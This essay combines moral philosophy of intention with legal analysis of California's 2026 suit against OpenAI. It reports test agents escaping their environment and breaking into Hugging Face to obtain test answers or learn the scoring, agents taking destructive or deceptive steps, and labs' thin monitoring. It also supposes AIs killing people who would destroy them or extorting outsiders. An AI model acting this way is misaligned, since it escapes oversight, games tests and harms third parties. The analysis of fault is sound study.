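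### The pilot who looks inward

The doctrine of double effect implies that the AI's intention could affect how wrong the killing was. Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, argues that this view is mistaken about the role of intention.

Thomson imagines a pilot who has orders to bomb a town with a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks us whether he may. According to double effect, we should tell him that he may drop the bombs if he intends to destroy the factory, but not if he intends to kill the children. Thomson finds it absurd that a pilot should decide what he may do by "looking inward" at his own intentions.

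Thomson also imagines Alfred, who buys what he thinks is poison and plans to give it to his dying wife. In fact, it is the only cure for her illness. Alfred is wicked, but surely he may give it to her, because she needs it to live. Thomson concludes that an agent's intention never affects whether an act is permissible, though it can affect how much the agent is at fault.

T. M. Scanlon defends a similar view in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. He thinks we confuse using a moral principle to decide what to do with using it afterwards to judge how someone decided. Suppose I break a promise to you to make money. You might later criticize me for putting money first. But the act was wrong because I had promised, and the money was not a good enough reason to break my word.

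Scanlon treats terror bombing in the same way. The rules of war allow attacks on military targets if the attackers take care to limit civilian deaths and the deaths are proportionate to the target's importance. Civilians are not military targets, even if killing them would shorten the war, so a raid on them is unjustified whatever the pilot intends. A raid on a factory that also terrifies the enemy is permissible only if the factory alone would have justified it.

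In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon calls the appeal of double effect "illusory". According to Moschella's summary, Steinhoff sees no moral difference between cases that differ only in the agent's intention. The usual comparison of the two bombers doesn't isolate intention, because one raid destroys a factory and the other doesn't.

An AI's intention doesn't seem to affect whether it may kill everyone. If the AI asked us whether it may heat the oceans or release a virus, we would say no to both without asking about its aims, because neither reaching the galaxies sooner nor holding power more securely could justify killing everyone. Alfred's case also has an AI counterpart. If a hostile system tries to poison a town with a chemical that happens to cure a local disease, its engineers should let the town have the chemical and switch the system off.

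Defenders of double effect can reply that the pilot's question is incomplete. Unless we know what the raid is for, we don't know whether he would turn back if the children left, or whether he would look for survivors to kill. Bratman's three marks of intention explain why knowing his aim helps us predict this. But this reply makes intention important because it affects what the pilot will do, so Thomson could accept it. She would only insist that we judge each of his acts by the reasons for and against it.

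*Intention, Character, and Double Effect* defends a deeper distinction. An agent causes both the effects it intends and those it merely foresees, but it *seeks* only the intended ones. This is a real difference in how the agent relates to the harm. But Scanlon can reply that this difference is a reason to think worse of the agent, and the victims might reasonably ask why it should matter to them.

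### What the victims could complain of

According to Quinn, people whom an agent uses can complain that it treated them as available for its purposes. Scanlon explains much the same complaint without mentioning intention. He holds that each person has a special authority over their own life and body, so the benefits that others could get from someone's organs don't justify an exception to the rule against killing. People whom an AI burned for fuel could complain that it treated their bodies as a common resource.

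People who froze because an AI had enclosed the sun could not say that the AI had used them, but they could say that it had acted as if they did not exist. Thomson thought this no less disrespectful. She compared three cases in which a worker is on a subway track as a train approaches. In the first, the worker drags another man out of an alcove and takes his place. In the second, the worker forces a way into the alcove and crushes the man inside. In the third, there is no alcove, and the worker shoves the other man in front of the train to stop it. Only the third worker uses the victim, but Thomson thought all three acts equally bad.

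She allowed that using people can be worse. She thought a starving prisoner who eats a baby does something far worse than someone who turns a trolley onto a bystander in self-defense. So an AI that harvested people might do something especially horrible, but the comparison with the subway workers suggests that the horror doesn't come simply from its needing them.

The people who froze might have the stronger complaint, because the AI could have spared them with so little loss to itself. Scanlon thinks that an act is wrong if any principle that permitted it would be one that somebody could reasonably reject. To decide this, we compare the burdens the principle would place on the people it affects with the burdens that forbidding the act would place on everyone else. A principle that allowed an AI to kill eight billion people to avoid a month's delay would be very easy to reject. An AI that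 killed people because they were about to destroy it would have much more at stake, though that wouldn't be enough to justify killing everyone. An indifferent killer may bear its victims no ill will, but then it also can't claim that they threatened it.

Victims who relied on the AI may also have a complaint about its intentions. Scanlon describes someone who tells his troubles to a friend who seems sympathetic but finds them ludicrous and plans to turn them into a comic novel. The friend wrongs him even if the novel never appears, because he would not have confided in the friend if he had known. People who asked an AI for advice about their health or their country's defenses while it was planning to overthrow them could make the same complaint. The complaint would apply whether the AI later killed them with a virus or let them die in the heat.

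### Threats, cruelty and outcomes worse than death

If Thomson and Scanlon are right, the difference between ends, means and by-products might matter only for predicting what an AI will do. It is certainly useful for that, but the claim that it matters only for prediction is harder to defend in cases involving threats, cruelty and outcomes worse than death.

Greenblatt considers the possibility that an AI would harm people to put pressure on somebody else, such as a distant civilization that cares about them. Another system could even pay the AI to carry out a threat. He thinks this is unlikely, but it would reverse the effect of outsiders' concern for people. If outsiders care enough to pay for people's survival, an indifferent AI has a reason to protect them, but an extortionist has a reason to hurt them. To predict which will happen, we need to know not only that somebody cares, but also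 whether the AI aims to be paid for keeping people safe or for agreeing to stop hurting them.

So far, intention has mattered only because it helps us predict what an agent will do. It is harder to explain in that way why cruelty matters. Scanlon discusses a case of Thomson's in which a doctor gives a suffering patient a lethal dose of painkiller and relishes the thought of being rid of the patient. The patient wants the drug, and no smaller dose would help. Thomson and Scanlon think that the doctor's malice doesn't make it impermissible to give the drug, and that the patient should not have to wait for a kinder doctor. But if a kinder doctor in the next room would give the same dose, most patients would prefer that doctor, even though they can predict what both will do.

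Scanlon's later book, *Moral Dimensions*, can accommodate this preference. According to Metapsychology's review, he distinguishes whether an act is permissible from what it *means*. The doctor's pleasure gives the patient a reason to resent the doctor and avoid them in future. Likewise, survivors of an AI's attack would have reason to regard an AI that enjoyed killing differently from one that had merely been careless, even if engineers had made both harmless. So the categories matter for more than prediction, though this doesn't show that they affect what it is permissible for an AI to do.

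Focusing on whether an AI intends harm is risky when considering outcomes worse than death. An AI might rewire everyone's brain so that they approved of it, or keep people alive in a world that catered to their spite as well as their kindness. In the second case, the AI might be trying to give people what they want, with a poor idea of what that is, rather than aiming at harm. The usual distinction between intended harm and by-products would class the suffering as a by-product, but it would result from the AI's interest in people and could continue for as long as that interest lasted.

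An indifferent AI might leave survivors to suffer in a ruined world, but it would have no reason to prolong their suffering. Only an AI that wanted something from people, or for them, would have a reason to keep them alive in conditions they would hate. If engineers could give an AI only a weak and unreliable concern for people, they would probably reduce the risk of death from industrial growth, but they might increase the risk of a life people would not have chosen. To reduce both risks, they would have to make the AI care about what people would agree to as well as whether they survive.

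## California's suit against OpenAI: recklessness and negligence in the people who build AI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test, while METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August that they mainly seemed to want to learn how the test was scored.

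On either account, the break-in was a means to something else, and any harm to Hugging Face's customers was a by-product. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He told reporters that he rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines", as Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, though he doesn't accuse the company of wanting the break-in. OpenAI disputes the suit, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

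### What California has to prove

Bonta is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares. For the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

Neither claim requires him to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in, though a criminal hacking charge probably would. The main federal statute covers people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorization, so a prosecutor would face the same gap as with the bank whose program learned to spoof. Prosecutors can charge the company but not the agents, and only the agents aimed to get in.

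California courts generally treat the Unfair Competition Law as imposing strict liability, or liability without fault. A company can break it by making a misleading statement that it sincerely believes, if the statement is likely to deceive the public. The company's state of mind matters mainly when judges set the penalty, because they consider wilfulness. But if Bonta argues that a practice was unlawful because it broke some other statute, he must also prove whatever fault that statute requires.

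Public nuisance usually requires fault. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the institute that wrote the *Model Penal Code*, covers interference that is intentional and unreasonable, or that results from negligence, recklessness or abnormally dangerous activity. An interference counts as intentional if the person knows it is substantially certain to result, so the owner of the insured aircraft would be causing it intentionally. In 2017, a California appeal court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing the hazard. OpenAI's lawyers may argue that Bonta has to prove similar knowledge.

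Bonta is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a judge counted each of the roughly 80 incidents that Bonta mentions as one violation by each defendant, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A judge could count violations differently, but Bonta's requests that OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them probably matter more.

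### "Ignored or missed"

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. This alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, which is different from knowing that they would attack Hugging Face. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which could be true even if OpenAI did not foresee it.

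Bonta also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped from their testing environment. The choice between those two verbs is the difference between recklessness and negligence. If an engineer recognized the signs and let the tests run anyway, he or she consciously disregarded a risk. If nobody noticed them, the company was at most negligent. OpenAI says that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. That suggests that nobody chose to let the attack continue, but OpenAI could still have been reckless about the risk of one. Several other allegations bear on this:

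- OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.
- It knew that its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks, and that they sometimes took destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task.
- It deliberately left out, during testing, protections that it builds into the models it releases.
- It did not carry out the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).
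- It told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

The third allegation may be less damning than it sounds, because there can be a good reason to test a model without its protections, just as carmakers have a good reason to crash cars. But testing a model this way makes containing it more important. The fourth allegation seems stronger, because OpenAI can hardly call a precaution unreasonable after promising to take it. The 80 incidents are evidence of what OpenAI foresaw only if it knew about them before July.

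OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He added that since July OpenAI has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions or goals.

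The first point has some support. Four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It alleges that AI models at several companies had acted in similar ways. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them.

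But a common practice can still be negligent. In the 1932 *T. J. Hooper* case, Judge Learned Hand held that tug owners should have fitted radios that would have warned their crews of a storm, although few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can lag behind what care requires. If every lab has seen agents misbehave, each lab will also find it harder to claim that it couldn't have expected the misbehavior.

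The measures OpenAI has taken since July are relevant to whether a judge needs to order more. They are weak evidence of what it foresaw beforehand, and California's rules of evidence bar plaintiffs from using later precautions to prove negligence, so that companies are not discouraged from taking them.

### Why these grades suit developers better than optimizers

In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT and directly accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of "reckless and willful conduct". According to the ABA Journal, Florida also alleges that OpenAI and Altman disregarded safety warnings from inside and outside the company. If they did, that would suggest they knew of the risk.

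Recklessness and negligence are both judged by comparing someone's conduct with what a law-abiding or reasonable person would have done. In a 1961 essay, H. L. A. Hart suggested judging negligence by asking whether the accused failed to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and whether the accused, given their own capacities, could have taken them. Suppose an AI system poisons a town because its model of the world doesn't include the town. The system failed to take precautions that a reasonable person would have taken, but it lacked the capacity to take them, whereas its engineers could have added the town to its model.

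Recklessness fits an optimizer slightly better, because a system can calculate a risk and take it anyway. But the risk must also be unjustified, and the system took it because its objective made it worth taking. When we call the risk unjustified, we are applying a standard that the system's makers failed to give it. Agents built on language models are a harder case, since many can explain that breaking into a computer is a crime. An agent that can explain this and breaks in anyway looks more like a culpable person. But fining the agent would achieve nothing, whereas fining the company gives its managers a reason to be more careful.

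In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Hand reduced negligence to a formula. Someone is negligent if they leave out a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability *P* of the harm multiplied by the size *L* of the loss:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that watching test agents around the clock costs $1 million, and that without it there is a 5% chance of a break-in that costs other people $100 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so a company that doesn't watch them is negligent. If its managers did this calculation and still decided against monitoring, they were reckless. A company that counts only its own losses may also decide against monitoring, and would then behave much like the indifferent system at the chemical plant. Having to pay damages makes the company count other people's losses too.

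### Risky agents without intentions

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin make a more general proposal in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that AI programs create risks on behalf of the people who design, deploy and use them, but lack human-like intentions. If liability depends on intention, people could escape it by leaving the act to a program. Ayres and Balkin would therefore hold programs to objective standards. In practice, this means holding the people behind them to a duty of reasonable care, to strict liability, or to a presumption that they intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

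Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. In the United States, a public official suing for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a language model invents a bribery conviction, it may be impossible to prove either. But the rule exists to keep fear of lawsuits from silencing people, and a program has no such fear. Ayres and Balkin compare the invented conviction to a defective product and would ask whether the companies that made the model took reasonable steps to prevent such errors.

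Their premise is questionable because some AI systems pass the counterfactual test for intending an outcome. Most of the proposal still holds, because people who deploy a system that aims at break-ins should be at least as careful as people whose system might cause one by mistake. But reasonable care would differ between the two cases. A simple barrier may be enough for an agent that would leave only by accident, but far too weak for one that gains something by leaving. So developers can't meet an objective standard without finding out what their system aims at.

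The presumption of intention is more worrying. The House of Lords applied a similar presumption to the driver Smith, and Parliament abolished it. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors in a criminal trial that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. These are strong reasons not to use the presumption to imprison anyone, but they carry little weight in civil cases about defamation or copyright, where a company can lose only money. No standard of care can replace intention in offences such as spoofing.

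Reasonable care is also hard to define when nobody has much experience of the risk. After a break-in, jurors may easily believe that anyone would have seen it coming. Strict liability avoids the question but makes careful companies pay too. For copyright, Ayres and Balkin suggest protecting companies that have taken a set of reasonable precautions. Regulators could do the same for safety testing, though they would have to update the list of precautions often. A list written in 2024 would probably not have covered hundreds of agents working together.

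### Looking away and helping

Abbott and Sarch's accomplice gap arises because a program can't commit a crime, so nobody can be its accomplice. Even when a human commits the crime, a developer rarely counts as an accomplice. Under the *Model Penal Code*, an accomplice must have the *purpose* of promoting or facilitating the crime. In a civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that social media companies were not liable for aiding a terrorist attack merely because they allegedly knew that the group responsible used their platforms.

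Willful blindness, the doctrine that would catch a bank manager who stops an inquiry into spoofing, requires less.

| Basis of liability | What someone must prove about the developer's state of mind | What in California's complaint bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| negligence | nothing, if a reasonable developer would have seen the risk | OpenAI "missed" the signs |
| recklessness | it was aware of a serious and unjustified risk and went ahead | it tested models that it knew to be dangerous |
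| willful blindness | it thought it highly probable that agents were escaping and avoided finding out | it "ignored" the signs, if somebody chose not to investigate them |
| being an accomplice | it wanted to help a crime happen | nothing |

The high threshold for accomplices makes sense when a customer commits the crime. If knowledge were enough, a shop that sold crowbars could be guilty of burglary because its owner was sure that a few buyers were burglars. The threshold makes much less sense for harm done by the developer's own AI agents, because there is no other offender to punish.

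### What a published safety test does to the company's fault

Suppose a company publishes a report showing that its new model tried to leave its test environment in one run out of 2,000. It then runs the model 10,000 more times, and an agent breaks into a hospital's server. Before the test, the company may have been negligent for not suspecting the danger, but after publishing the report it can't claim it was unaware of it. Does it now *know*, in the criminal law's sense?

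The *Model Penal Code* defines knowledge differently for circumstances and results. The company knows that the model sometimes tries to escape, which is a circumstance, but it caused the break-in knowingly only if it was practically certain of that result. With 10,000 runs, it should expect five attempts, and the chance of none is only about 0.7%. If its barriers stop 99% of attempts, the chance of at least one break-in is about 5%, so the company is reckless at most. If they stop only half, the chance is about 92%. Because of the published test, conduct that would otherwise be negligent is usually reckless, but it is knowing only if the company also knows that its barriers are poor.

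The report can also affect whether others are at fault. A rival that reads it and runs a similar model without better barriers is now aware of the risk, and one that doesn't read it may be negligent for not keeping up.

If publishing test results can only increase a company's fault, managers have a reason not to publish them or not to test at all. Courts could counter this by treating a failure to test as negligence in itself. They could also count publication in the company's favor when deciding whether a risk was justified, because it lets outsiders protect themselves. They should not give the same credit for reassurance. Part of Bonta's case is that OpenAI promised strict controls it did not have, and such promises leave outsiders less protected.

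### Whose wishes came true

People who work on AI risk often sort disasters into misuse, misalignment and accident. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, objects to this in *Misalignment and misuse: whose values are manifest?* (2020), pointing out that the labels depend on whose wishes the disaster fulfilled. A disaster is called misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if it served the AI's goals but its creators did not want it, and an accident if nobody in charge wanted it.

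Grace imagines Bob, who is considering an AI system that plans business strategy. It will make his company thrive, but he suspects that if everyone buys such systems, they will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys it anyway, as do many others, and eventually the systems use all the universe's resources to make many 21st-century businesses nominally succeed. The outcome fits the AIs' goals, so it looks like misalignment. Bob chose it knowingly and got his thriving business, so it also looks like misuse. It may also have been an accident by the legislators or manufacturers who left the decision to people like Bob. Grace concludes that Bob's choice and the AI's values together produced the outcome, and that it could easily happen in an ordinary economy.

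The July break-in is similarly hard to label. The agents pursued a test result by means that OpenAI did not want, which sounds like misalignment, and from OpenAI's side the break-in was an accident. But if Bonta is right, OpenAI also got to develop powerful models quickly, as it wanted, and left the public to protect itself from the experiments.

The labels work better if we apply them to one agent at a time, as criminal lawyers do with their grades of fault. The designers, the training process and the resulting policy can all have different aims, and Bob has his own. Bob is aware of a risk, but he is reckless only if the risk from his one purchase is unjustified, and he can reasonably reply that his purchase makes almost no difference. The company that sells the system to a million people like him can't give that reply. The company could be at fault under Ayres and Balkin's standard of reasonable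 care, but Bob probably would not be, because most reasonable people in his position would buy the system too.
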